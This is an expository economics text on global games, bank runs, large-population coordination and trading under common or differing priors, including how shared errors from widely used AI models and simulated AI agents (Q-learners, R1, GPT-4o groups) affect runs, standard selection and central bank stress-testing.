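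Φ⁻¹(θ\*) = (α/√β)(θ\* − z) − √(1 + α/β) Φ⁻¹(c).

As a function of θ\*, the left side is a curve whose slope is never less than √(2π), or about 2.5. The right side is a straight line with slope α/√β. If the line's slope is at most √(2π), it crosses the curve exactly once for every forecast, so there is one equilibrium. If the slope is greater, the line crosses the curve three times for some forecasts.

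Suppose the cost is 0.5, the forecast is 0.5 and private errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, so √β is 10. If the forecast's error has a standard deviation of 0.25, then α is 16, the ratio α/√β is 1.6, and the only equilibrium has θ\* = 0.5. If that standard deviation is 0.15 instead, the ratio is 4.4 and there are three equilibria, with θ\* at 0.016, 0.5 and 0.984. Almost any peg that can be saved survives in one of the two extreme equilibria, and almost any peg that can be broken falls in the other. The middle equilibrium is unstable because a slight change in speculators' expectations would push them toward one of the extremes.

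The forecast has a disproportionate influence even when there is only one equilibrium. In the case with a ratio of 1.6, lowering the forecast from 0.5 to 0.4 raises θ\* from 0.5 to 0.66. Speculators respond both to what the forecast implies about the peg and to how they expect other speculators to react to it.

The condition for uniqueness is that the standard deviation of the private error is at most 2.5 times the square of the public error's standard deviation. Halving the public error cuts this limit to a quarter. A better shared forecast can therefore make a market less predictable unless people's own information improves much faster.

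### When nobody knows that the error is shared

An AI model's forecast works as a public signal only if its users know that the others see it too, and know that the others know this. Otherwise, they can learn about the peg from the forecast but can't use it to coordinate.

Suppose each speculator privately consults the same model and believes that the error in their estimate is independent of the others' errors. They have no other information, so they attack when their estimate of the peg's strength is below 0.5. If the peg's strength is 0.7 and the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1, then 2.3% of speculators attack and the peg holds. If they all have the same error, usually nobody attacks, but 2.3% of the time everyone does and the peg breaks.

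The pattern with shared errors is not a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, because the speculators are wrong about how their errors are related. If they all discovered that they had the same forecast, and that the others had discovered it too, they would again be playing the game with two equilibria.

### Depositors who know that they share a source

In *Deposit Clustering*, Sverchkov and Wang (2025) study a case in between, where depositors know they share an error but not how large it is. The bank runs of 2023 motivated their work. Many depositors at Silicon Valley Bank worked in technology and relied on venture capitalists for financial news.

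The model divides a bank's depositors into K communities of equal size. Depositor i in community k sees the signal

x = θ + σεₖ + δνᵢ,

where θ is now the health of the bank, σεₖ is an error shared by the whole community and δνᵢ is a tiny individual error. The individual error could represent small differences in how people read the same news. It prevents the signal from being exactly common knowledge, so there is only one equilibrium, in which depositors withdraw if their signal is below a cutoff. Sverchkov and Wang proved that the cutoff rises as the number of communities falls, so depositors become more inclined to run.

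In one of their illustrations, a depositor who withdraws gets 1. A depositor who stays gets 1 + θ if nobody else withdraws, and a third of that if everyone else withdraws. The community error is equally likely to be anything between −0.5 and 0.5. With countless tiny communities, depositors withdraw if their signal is below 0.417. With two communities the cutoff is 0.458, and with one it is 0.5. If nobody else withdrew, staying would be worthwhile whenever θ was above 0.

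To see why, suppose one depositor's signal is 0.5 and every other depositor withdraws if their own signal is below 0.5. For simplicity, let the bank's true health be either 0.75 or 0.25.

If the errors are independent, fewer depositors withdraw when the bank is healthier. A quarter of the other depositors withdraw when θ is 0.75, and three quarters when it is 0.25. Staying then pays 1.75 × 5/6 = 1.46 in the first case and 1.25 × 1/2 = 0.63 in the second. The average is 1.04, which is more than withdrawing pays.

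If all the depositors belong to one community, they have almost the same signal as this depositor. Whether they withdraw depends on tiny differences in how they read it, which are unrelated to the bank's true health. A small run is therefore as likely as a large one, whether θ is 0.75 or 0.25. The average payoff from staying falls to 1.00, so the depositor no longer prefers to stay.

The depositor has the same beliefs about the bank and about the size of the run in both cases, but the relationship between the two is different. A large run does the most damage when the bank would otherwise have earned the most, and independent errors make that combination less likely.

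The result depends on this assumption about damage. In the speculators' game with a cost of 0.5, the cutoff would stay at 0.5 if the speculators knew they had both a shared error and tiny individual errors. The shared error would still make them either all attack or all hold back.

Runs also become more costly, partly because each community withdraws almost as a block. In one numerical example, merging two communities raises the expected social cost of runs as much as a 4.17% fall in the bank's return would. A bank can reduce clustering by opening branches in different places. Rules that separate the balance sheets of its national subsidiaries have the opposite effect, because each subsidiary then has fewer communities of depositors.

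Depositors have no incentive to correct the problem. Given a choice between the community's signal and an equally accurate one of their own, they would choose the community's, because they can also use it to predict what their neighbours will do. In the hiring game, however, a firm could gain by using a source that its rivals did not.

### When shared information prevents runs

More accurate information can also prevent runs, even if everyone gets it from the same source. In the example of the peg with a strength of 0.7, the shared error caused a mistaken attack 2.3% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation of that error from 0.1 to 0.05 would lower this to about once in 30,000 times.

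Sverchkov and Wang found a similar effect in a version of their model where people dislike uncertainty about the fundamentals. With a single community, a smaller error always lowers the cutoff, so people are less inclined to run. With several communities, accuracy helps only up to a point, because a moderate error makes the communities' signals differ, which restores some of the link between a healthy bank and a small run. They suggest that this may be a reason for regulators to leave some ambiguity in what they disclose.

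This favours accuracy in a single widely used AI model. But their result relies on the small individual errors that keep the signal from being fully public. A very accurate forecast that is common knowledge rules out runs on banks strong enough to survive any run, but banks of middling strength could still either suffer a run or avoid one.

Users may also not know how accurate a model is. Ui (2024), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, considers investors who judge each option by the worst case they think possible. A project is equally likely to be good or bad, and it succeeds only if it is good and more than two thirds of the investors join. Each investor who joins earns 2 if the project succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. Without any signals, everyone investing is an equilibrium.

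Now each investor gets a private signal, and the signals might be perfectly accurate or completely useless. Investors with a bad signal stay out because they fear that it is accurate. Those with a good signal also stay out, because they fear that the signals are useless, in which case half of the others would have bad signals and stay out, and the project would fail.

Ui finds that news of uncertain quality makes people more likely to choose the safe action. Lenders become more likely to refuse to renew a loan, since keeping their money is safe, and speculators become less likely to attack a currency, since doing nothing is safe. If the users of an AI model of unknown reliability are this cautious, the model could therefore make runs by lenders more likely and currency attacks less likely.

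### Small errors in reading a coordination signal

Players can also coordinate on something that has no bearing on the bank or the currency, such as a rumour that everyone knows to be false. Economists call such a signal a sunspot. It is a correlation device, like the referee in the game of Chicken.

*Private sunspots in games of coordinated attack* (Mitkov, 2025) adds a defender who chooses how profitable a successful attack will be. The defender does not see the sunspot, and the attackers cannot see the defender's choice. Suppose an attack costs 0.3 and succeeds if at least half of the speculators join. A defender who expects an attack with probability q spends enough on defences to reduce the prize for success to 1 − q.

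If everyone sees the sunspot perfectly, they can attack whenever it takes certain values, as long as the prize covers the cost. Any probability of attack from 0 to 0.7 is then possible, and the theory doesn't determine which one will occur.

Now suppose each speculator reads the sunspot with a tiny private error. A speculator whose reading is at the point where speculators switch from waiting to attacking thinks every share of attackers is equally likely. That speculator therefore gives the attack a 50% chance of success, and is indifferent between waiting and attacking only if the prize is 0.6. The defender chooses that prize only if the probability of attack is 0.4, so 0.4 is the only possible probability of attack in any equilibrium where sunspots matter.

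In a global game with very small errors, the strength of the peg determines whether it breaks. Here the attack stays random, but the model determines its probability, which changes gradually with the payoffs. Mitkov applies the same method to a bank run in which a policymaker reschedules payments after the run begins. The result requires a defender whose response makes attacks less attractive as they become more likely, because with a fixed prize nothing would adjust to make the speculator at the switching point indifferent.

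### AI agents in a run on a fund

Researchers have begun to put AI agents in these games. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors, of whom 30 could either redeem their shares for 1 each or stay. To pay out 1, the fund had to sell assets worth 1.25. If W investors redeemed, each of those who stayed received

2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ measures the health of the fund's investments. It is efficient to redeem only if θ is below 0.5. If everyone knows θ, there are two equilibria between 0.5 and roughly 0.77. In the worst case, a run destroys about 36% of the total value that all 50 investors would otherwise receive. If investors have precise private signals instead, there is one equilibrium, with a cutoff of about 0.57, and the most that a run can destroy is about 23%.

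The researchers tested two kinds of agent. The simpler kind learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each agent keeps a running score for each action in each situation, usually chooses the action with the higher score, and experiments less over time. These agents trained for 500,000 rounds. The other kind was DeepSeek's R1, a language model released in 2025. Each investor was a separate copy of R1 with the same instructions and the randomness setting at zero.

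When the agents knew θ, the Q-learners all redeemed if it was below about 0.56 and all stayed if it was above. At that value, an investor would be indifferent between redeeming and staying if each of the others decided by tossing a coin. The copies of R1 agreed when θ was below 0.5 or above 0.77, but often disagreed in between. Some stayed because they expected the others to choose the efficient outcome. Others redeemed because they expected a run, treated both actions as equally likely, or prepared for the worst.

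Identical models with identical instructions did not all act alike, because tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to lead the copies to different conclusions. When each copy got its own noisy signal of θ, they all reasoned in terms of a cutoff, and their behaviour was close to the theory's prediction. In one round with θ at 0.55 and signals accurate to within 0.05, 16 of the 30 redeemed. The theoretical cutoff implies about 21 or 22 redemptions on average, so these agents did not run more than the theory predicts.

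The Q-learners shared an error when the fund could default. In this version, θ is the probability that the investment pays off, and investors who stay get nothing if it fails. The average payoffs are unchanged, and R1 behaved much as before. But the Q-learners now kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.85, even though staying is better above 0.77 whatever the others do. After a few defaults, an agent stopped staying, so it never learned that staying paid off on average. All 30 agents made this mistake, and shared errors of this kind can also affect which standard a population settles on.

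Anand and colleagues suggest that language models, unlike human investors, do not naturally share the conventions that help people coordinate, but they compared the models' behaviour only with theory and did not run the game with people. The private signals had independent errors, so the study shows how copies of one model reason about a run, but not what happens when they all misjudge the fund in the same way.

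### AI speculators compared with people

Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, compared Q-learners with people, using published experiments on similar games. Two speculators decided whether to attack at a cost of 18. A successful attack paid θ, which here measures how vulnerable the economy is. If θ was between 0 and 100, an attack succeeded only if both speculators took part. If θ was above 100, one was enough. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 separate sessions.

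When θ stayed the same long enough for the agents to learn it, they almost always attacked together if it was above 36 and rarely did if it was below. At 36, a player who attacks breaks even on average when the other player has a 50% chance of attacking. In a comparable experiment with people, both players attacked only about 12% of the time. But each pair of Q-learners played together until their strategies had not changed for 10,000 rounds, which is far more practice than human subjects get.

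When θ varied and each agent had only a private signal of it, the comparison depended on how accurate the signals were:

| Private signals | AI speculators compared with theory | AI speculators compared with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | usually attack more readily | attack less readily |
| Inaccurate | attack less readily | attack more readily |

Yang attributes the difference between Q-learners and people to how they respond to poor information. Q-learners overestimate how likely the other player is to attack, while people become pessimistic about it.

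Yang also gave both agents the same signal, so that they shared its whole error. When signals were noisy, this made attacks less likely than private signals did, but the cutoff varied more from session to session. In the human experiments that Yang cites, shared signals made attacks more likely and more predictable. People could coordinate on the shared signal. A Q-learner has no beliefs about what others know, so it cannot take into account that the other agent sees the same signal.

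Yang's most alarming finding is that the agents always attacked when they both saw an irrelevant random number. Yang concludes that AI speculators are vulnerable to market sentiment, but agents that attack regardless of the number are in effect ignoring it. Yang reports that θ has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. With those values, attacking without any information would earn about 2 on average even if the other player never attacked, so always attacking was the best response to having no useful information.

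The two studies do not support a general claim that AI agents run together more than people do. The Q-learners in the fund ran too often because of how they learned, and the copies of R1 behaved much as the theory predicts or coordinated less than it allows. Both games are also much simpler than a real market.

### Central banks test for herding

Central banks have started similar work. In April 2026, the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that it was simulating the risks from AI. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the tests would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off.

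In June the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a joint project with the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank. According to the announcement, *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), the project will simulate a financial market in which language models manage portfolios, and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. It aims to find out what makes their decisions more or less correlated. The announcement gave no results.

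Later that month Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave a speech about AI. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, argued that progress in AI was accelerating and that central banks should prepare for more surprises. She also warned that trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

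By October the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). In November its Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported that Michael Barr, a US Federal Reserve governor, raised the same concern about depositors, warning that AI agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond. Barr also pointed to the risk of traders relying on a few models trained on overlapping data.

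These warnings are mostly about the danger of similar models. The theory suggests that simulations should also vary what the agents know about one another. Agents that share an error without knowing it can all run by mistake, and a more accurate model would make this rarer. But if they know they all see the same forecast, greater accuracy could make it harder to predict whether they will run.

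## Large populations choosing between two standards

People choosing between two computers or two file formats want to act with the crowd, as depositors do in a bank run, but for years rather than a day. Two well-known results suggest that in a large population, almost nobody will regret their choice after seeing everyone else's, and accidents will almost never displace an established standard. Both results assume independence between players, and a correlation of about 0.01 can be enough to overturn either.

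### Why large crowds have few regrets

In *Structural Robustness of Large Games*, Kalai (2006) describes a game in which each of n players chooses computer I or computer M. Each player is equally likely to prefer either one and knows only their own preference. A player earns 0.1 for choosing the computer they prefer, plus 0.9 times the share of the other players who make the same choice.

Everyone choosing I is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing M. Everyone choosing their favourite is also an equilibrium, because each player expects the others to split evenly. With only two players, this third equilibrium often leads to regret, because half the time their tastes differ and each earns 0.1 when switching would have earned 0.9.

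In a large population, the split is usually close to even. A player who prefers M regrets choosing it only if more than 5/9 of the others chose I. With 100 players, the chance of a split uneven enough for someone to regret their choice is 27%. With 1,000 players it is 0.04%, and with 10,000 it is about 10⁻²⁸.

Kalai (2001), in *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games*, proved that this happens in a wide class of games. For any small gain ε there are constants A and B, with B below 1, such that in every equilibrium with n players

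P(someone could gain more than ε by switching in hindsight) ≤ A·Bⁿ.

The theorem has three main conditions. Types must be independent. A player's payoff may depend on the proportion of other players who have each type and choose each action, but not on who those players are. A small change in these proportions must change payoffs only slightly. Kalai uses a game to show why the last condition matters. One expert knows which computer is better, and everyone else chooses by tossing a coin. About half the players will want to switch after seeing the expert's choice, however large the population is.

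Kalai (2004), in *Large Robust Games*, showed that these equilibria also hold if players move one after another, talk to each other first or revise their choices. An analyst can therefore predict the outcome without knowing such details.

### Adding a common taste

In *Learning and Stability in Big Uncertain Games*, Kalai and Shmaya (2015) correlate the players' tastes through a hidden state. One of the two computers appeals to 70% of people, but nobody knows which one. Each player is still equally likely to prefer either.

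With Kalai's payoffs, choosing your favourite looks even safer than before. A player who prefers M expects 58% of the others to prefer it too, so choosing M gives an average payoff of 0.62 and choosing I gives 0.38. But once everyone has chosen, about 30% of the players are in the minority. Each of them gets 0.37 and would have got 0.63 by choosing the other standard. With 100 players, the chance that at least one regrets their choice is 99.9%, and it approaches certainty as the population grows.

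This stops being an equilibrium if players choose one after another. Later players could tell from the first few dozen choices which computer is more popular, and those who preferred the other one would choose the popular one instead.

Correlation also creates an equilibrium in which everyone chooses the computer they like less. A player who prefers M expects 58% of the others to prefer M and therefore to choose I. Choosing I then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.58 = 0.52, while choosing M has an expected payoff of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.48.

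In a large population with independent tastes, the worst equilibrium has an average payoff of 0.55. The best possible outcome, in which everyone uses the same computer, has an average payoff of 0.95, so the price of anarchy is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.73. With correlated tastes, the best average payoff rises to 0.97 because everyone can use the computer that most people like. The worst equilibrium then has an average payoff of at most 0.52, so the price of anarchy is at least 0.97/0.52, or about 1.86.

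A much weaker common component can also cause regret. It only has to push the split beyond 5/9, which in this model requires a correlation of just over 0.012 between any two players' tastes.

In *Large Games*, Gradwohl and Kalai (2021) give an example in which people want to avoid a crowd. Two thirds of a population know whether tonight's television programme is good, and stay at home if it is and go out if it isn't. The others don't care about the programme and want to go out only if less than half of the population does. They can't tell whether the streets will be empty or crowded, so any plan they make will leave some of them with regrets on either the good nights or the bad ones.

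Gradwohl and Kalai describe independence as a main limitation of these results and partly relax it. Stability still holds if types are only pairwise independent, meaning that one player's type gives no information about any other single player's. It also holds with certain local dependencies, such as those between neighbours. Neither extension covers a taste shared by the whole population.

Pairwise independence also gives a weaker guarantee. In the computer game, it limits the chance of regret to about 81/n. With 10,000 players, this bound is about 0.8%, which is small but far larger than 10⁻²⁸.

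### What replaces the law of large numbers

The law of large numbers says that the average of many independent choices is close to its expected value. If choices share a common component c, this remains true only once c is known. The variance of the share of players who choose computer I has two parts:

Var(share) = Var(expected share given c) + (average variance of one choice given c)/n.

In the example with a hidden state, the variance of the share is 0.04 + 0.21/n. It falls toward 0.04 as the population grows, so the share has a standard deviation of at least 0.2 however many players there are.

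Hellwig (2022), in *Incomplete-information games in large populations with anonymity*, shows that this split into a common part and a private part follows if, in a very large population, an agent's beliefs about the others would stay the same if any two of them swapped names. Given some common component, the others' types must then be independent and the law of large numbers holds.

Mean-field games apply the same idea to behaviour over time. Each player responds to the distribution of a population so large that no individual affects it. If all the randomness is private, that distribution follows a single path, which the players can work out in advance. With common noise, meaning shocks that reach everyone, the path depends on the history of those shocks. An equilibrium then has to specify what players do after each history, and players can predict the population only as well as they can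 predict the shocks.

Planning for the average of these paths can be a mistake. Suppose a standard is useful only if at least 60% of people adopt it. Its expected share is 50% whether tastes are independent or correlated as above. But in a large population, it almost never reaches 60% if tastes are independent, and reaches it half the time if they are correlated. In *Compressed Equilibrium in Large Repeated Games of Incomplete Information*, Kalai and Shmaya (2013) therefore let players replace individual randomness with its average, but not their uncertainty about the hidden state.

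If the hidden state lasts, players can learn it. In the computer game, one day's sales would show which computer most people prefer. Players who like the other one would then switch, and nobody would have regrets the next day. Kalai and Shmaya (2015) prove that in repeated games of this kind, all but a limited number K of periods are predictable and nearly free of regret, provided the public information is not too noisy. K depends on the players' initial beliefs and the accuracy required, but it does not grow with the population.

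Learning does not help against shocks that are new each time, such as a traffic accident during rush hour. The hidden state can also change. If it changes with probability λ in each period, up to a fraction of about λK of all periods may be unstable. An update to a widely used AI model could be such a change. Kalai and Shmaya assume that players know when a change has happened, but an AI model's users often would not.

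### How rare mistakes select a standard

Players can also change standards by mistake. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied populations in which players move toward the standard that has been working best but occasionally make mistakes. In the very long run, these mistakes determine which standard the population uses.

Suppose 100 players all use the same one of two equally good standards. In each period, each player slips with probability 0.01 and uses the other standard. Everyone then returns to whichever standard was more popular, so slips do not accumulate. Displacing the current standard therefore requires about half the players to slip in the same period. If slips are independent, the probability of this is about 6 × 10⁻⁷².

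Suppose a shared fault, such as a bad software update, also makes everyone use the other standard once in 10,000 periods on average. The table shows the expected number of periods before at least half of the players slip at the same time.

| Players | Independent slips only | With the shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1,700 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 41 million | 10,000 |
| 20 | 590 trillion | 10,000 |
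| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁷¹ | 10,000 |

The wait grows exponentially with the population when slips are independent, but with the shared fault it stops depending on population size once there are more than a handful of players.

The shared fault also affects which standard does better in the long run. Suppose an old standard gives each user a payoff of 6 whatever the others do, and a new one gives each user a payoff of 10 times the share of players who use it. Everyone gets 10 if they all use the new standard, but it is the better choice only if more than 60% of players use it.

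Moving a population of 100 players from the old standard to the new one takes 61 simultaneous slips, while moving it back takes only 41. If slips are independent, the probabilities of these moves are about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁵ and 10⁻⁵⁴. The population therefore spends almost all its time on the old standard, even though everyone would be better off with the new one.

The old standard is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for a player who expects half of the others to use each standard. Mailath and colleagues found that rare, independent mistakes select the risk-dominant equilibrium in large populations. H. Peyton Young made the same prediction in 1993 for games with two actions, as *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) notes.

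Shared faults can reverse this. If a fault moves everyone to the new standard once in 10,000 periods and back to the old one once in 30,000, the population spends about 75% of its time on the new standard. The number of slips needed in each direction no longer matters. Correlated mistakes raise the average payoff here from about 6 to 9, but they would lower it if the risk-dominant standard were also the better one.

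The kind of fault matters too. If the fault confuses the players, so that each tosses a coin to choose a standard, then in that period there is a 1.8% chance that at least 61 of the 100 players choose the new standard and a 97% chance that at least 41 choose the old one. The old standard is then favoured again, and its advantage grows with the population. The outcome in a large population depends on where the fault sends people and how often it sends them in each direction.

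*Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2015) studies a related model in which groups can move together, either by mistake or deliberately when it benefits their members. As mistakes become rare, the model selects strong Nash equilibria, in which no group can benefit its members by moving together, along with certain repeating cycles. In the example with two standards, only the new standard is a strong Nash equilibrium, since everyone could gain by leaving the old one together. However, this result relies on groups pursuing their members' interests, which copies of an AI model that share a fault have no particular tendency to do.

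### Populations of one language model

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tests how groups of AI agents settle on a convention. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and new pairs kept playing until the group agreed on a word or reached a time limit.

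The researchers used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, all well behind today's best language models. Each group contained copies of a single model. To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers measured how likely each model was to pick each word for every possible memory, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. They checked that the results closely matched those from groups in which the models made every choice directly.

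Individual preferences predicted group choices poorly. Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where individual agents had none. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Four models had nearly identical individual tendencies for the pair "her" and "his", but groups of QwQ-32B or Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his".

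Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they had no individual preference, but groups increasingly settled on "African":

| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on "African" |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Two separate groups of three agents would settle on the same word only about 52% of the time, compared with about 96% for two groups of 100. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large Llama groups never reached agreement.

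Flint and colleagues explain this with a mean-field equation. If xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j),

where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents whose memories change, and the second counts those who arrive at memory k. In a very large group, the random choices average out and the equation determines the path.

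In this experiment, the common component is the model the agents use. Once you know the model, you can predict how a large group will behave, but the prediction can be completely different for another model.

In some cases, agreement on either word was stable, and which one a group reached depended on where it started. If a large group did settle on the less favoured word, it would tend to stay there. Clearing every agent's memory at once would be a shared shock that returned the whole group to its starting point, from which large groups reliably reach the favoured word.

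### How much independence is enough?

In practice, even AI agents that use the same model differ in their prompts, memories and contexts. In the simulated fund, copies of R1 sometimes disagreed even though they had the same instructions. One could reasonably object that such differences make the agents partly independent, but whether they are independent enough depends on the result in question.

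In Flint and colleagues' study, agents had different memories and made separate random choices, but large groups still reached the same outcome. A shared tendency was enough to produce this result, and independent randomness only made the tendency's effect more reliable. Mixing different models might change the result, but the researchers did not test mixed groups.

To avoid regret in the computer game, players need almost uncorrelated tastes, because a correlation just above 0.012 can be too much. But the game can tolerate a fault that affects only some of the players. If the fault makes up to one player in nine choose I, and the rest independently choose their favourites, the split stays within 5/9. Gradwohl and Kalai report more generally that if no player has much influence on any other, the number of unpredictable players an equilibrium can tolerate grows in proportion to the population.

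Long-run selection by mistakes needs far more independence. The shared fault that strikes once in 10,000 periods gives any two players' mistakes a correlation of about 0.01. By Kish's formula, the 100 players are equivalent to about 51 independent ones. But 50 independent players would take about 10³⁶ periods to displace a standard, whereas these 100 take about 10,000. The effective number of players does not predict the waiting time because displacement depends on a very rare event.

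Even if the correlation between every pair of players is zero, many players can still slip at once. Suppose that exactly one of the 100 players slips in 98% of periods, nobody slips in about 2%, and 50 players chosen at random slip together once in 2,475 periods. Each player then slips 1% of the time, and any two slip together 0.01% of the time, as if they were independent. Testing every pair of players would not reveal that half the population sometimes slips together.

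For rare faults, the number of players a single fault can reach is therefore a more useful measure. In the game with an old and a new standard, it takes 41 slips to displace the new one. If 50 of the 100 players use a shared model, one fault that sends them all to the old standard is enough. If only 35 use it, at least six of the other 65 players also have to slip in the same period. If the fault occurs once in 10,000 periods, it coincides with those six or more slips about once in 200 million periods. Spreading users across several models can make displacement much rarer, as long as the same fault cannot affect all the models.

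## Traders with and without a common prior

Depositors and computer buyers do well when others make the same choice, but a trader needs someone to take the other side of the trade. Two traders with a common prior won't knowingly bet against each other just because they have different private information, since each can learn from the other's willingness to bet. Traders with different priors can knowingly bet against each other, and can even push an asset's price above what any of them thinks it is worth.

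### Why traders with the same prior cannot agree to disagree

Suppose an asset pays 1 if a coin lands heads on its next toss and 0 otherwise. Two traders don't know the coin's bias, and both start by thinking that every possible bias is equally likely. Each privately sees one earlier toss. The trader who sees heads values the asset at 2/3, and the one who sees tails values it at 1/3. If they tell each other these values, each can work out what the other saw, and both will then value the asset at 1/2.

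*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) uses this example to illustrate a general theorem. If two people have the same prior, and their posterior probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let E be the narrowest event that is common knowledge between the traders, and suppose it is common knowledge that the first trader's probability is a and the second's is b. E covers several things that the first trader might have learned, and her probability must be a in every one of these cases. Averaged over E, it is therefore also a. By the same argument, the second trader's probability averages b over E. With a common prior, both averages are the same number:

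a = P(asset pays 1 | E) = b.

Traders can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann describes a case in which one person's probability is 1/2, the other's is 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. They can differ because the second person isn't sure that the first knows the second's probability.

Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two people with a common prior need to exchange only about 1/ε² bits to bring their estimates within ε of each other with high probability, no matter how much each of them knows. For ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 100 bits.

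### A bet that looks good to both sides

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) applies similar reasoning to trade. In its example, slightly adapted here, a buyer and a seller consider trading an asset at a price of 0.5. One of five signals occurs, and each trader learns only roughly which one. The table shows their common prior and what each learns.

| Signal | Probability, asset pays 1 | Probability, asset pays 0 | Buyer learns | Seller learns |
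| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the signal is 3. The buyer knows only that it is 3 or 4, and values the asset at 0.20/0.30 = 2/3. The seller knows only that it is 2 or 3, and values the asset at 0.10/0.30 = 1/3. Both seem to gain from trading at a price of 0.5.

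A more careful buyer would ask whether the seller's consent reveals anything. If the signal were 4, the seller would value the asset at 0.20/0.45, or 4/9, and would still want to sell. Consent therefore doesn't help the buyer tell 3 from 4, and the trade still looks good. The seller can reason the same way about the buyer.

The mistake becomes clear at the ends of the table. At signal 1, the seller knows that the asset is worth 0.8 and refuses to sell. A buyer who has learned "1 or 2" can infer from the seller's consent that the signal is 2 and the asset is worth only 0.25, so this buyer should refuse. At signal 5, the asset is worth 0.2 and the buyer refuses. A seller who has learned "4 or 5" can infer from the buyer's consent that the signal is 4 and the asset is worth 0.75, so this seller should refuse too. That leaves only signal 3, where the asset is worth exactly 0.5 and neither side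 gains, so traders who dislike risk even slightly will not trade at all.

If both traders ignored this reasoning, they would trade at signals 2, 3 and 4, which occur half the time. Each would expect a profit every time, but on average neither would make one. Each would be treating the other's consent as uninformative, which is correct only if the other's reasons for trading are unrelated to the asset's payoff. Here both traders' information is correlated with the payoff, so one trader's consent is evidence that the trade is bad for the other.

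A bet only moves money from one trader to the other, so their gains add up to zero. If the traders share a prior and it is common knowledge that both expect to gain, then both expect to gain given the same event E. This is impossible, because their expected gains given E must also add up to zero.

Milgrom and Stokey assume that traders are not risk-lovers and have already made every trade they want for reasons such as insurance. New private information then gives them no reason to trade again. The price can still jump from 0.5 to 0.8 without anyone trading if the traders' combined information shows that the signal is 1.

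### Traders who start from different priors

Now suppose the traders have no private information, but one's prior probability that the asset will pay 1 is 0.6 and the other's is 0.4. At a price of 0.5, the first wants to buy and the second wants to sell, and each expects to gain 0.1. They can explain their reasoning to each other in full and still trade, because each attributes the other's willingness to trade to a different prior, not to hidden evidence.

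If two traders' priors are close, they expect to gain little from trade. With priors of 0.51 and 0.49, their expected gains add up to 0.02, so a trading fee above 0.02 would prevent the bet.

Efficiency is harder to define without a common prior, because the price of anarchy compares expectations over a single prior. Each trader expects to gain under their own prior and expects the other to lose. Under any single probability p, the buyer's expected gain is p − 0.5 and the seller's is 0.5 − p, which sum to zero. If both traders are risk-averse, at least one of them is worse off whatever p is.

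Traders with different priors will keep trading only if they also disagree about what news means. Milgrom and Stokey's result requires the traders to agree only about how likely each signal is if the asset will pay 1 and if it will pay 0. Once the optimist and the pessimist have bet as much as they want, news that they interpret the same way gives them no reason to trade again.

### How a price can exceed everyone's valuation

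In 1978 Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed that disagreement of this kind can raise an asset's price above every trader's own valuation. In a simple example, good or bad news about the asset will arrive tomorrow, and everyone thinks the two are equally likely. Believers think the news is informative, while sceptics think it isn't. There are many traders of each kind, they don't mind risk, and nobody can sell an asset they don't own.

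| | Today | After good news | After bad news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believers' valuation | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Sceptics' valuation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Price | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

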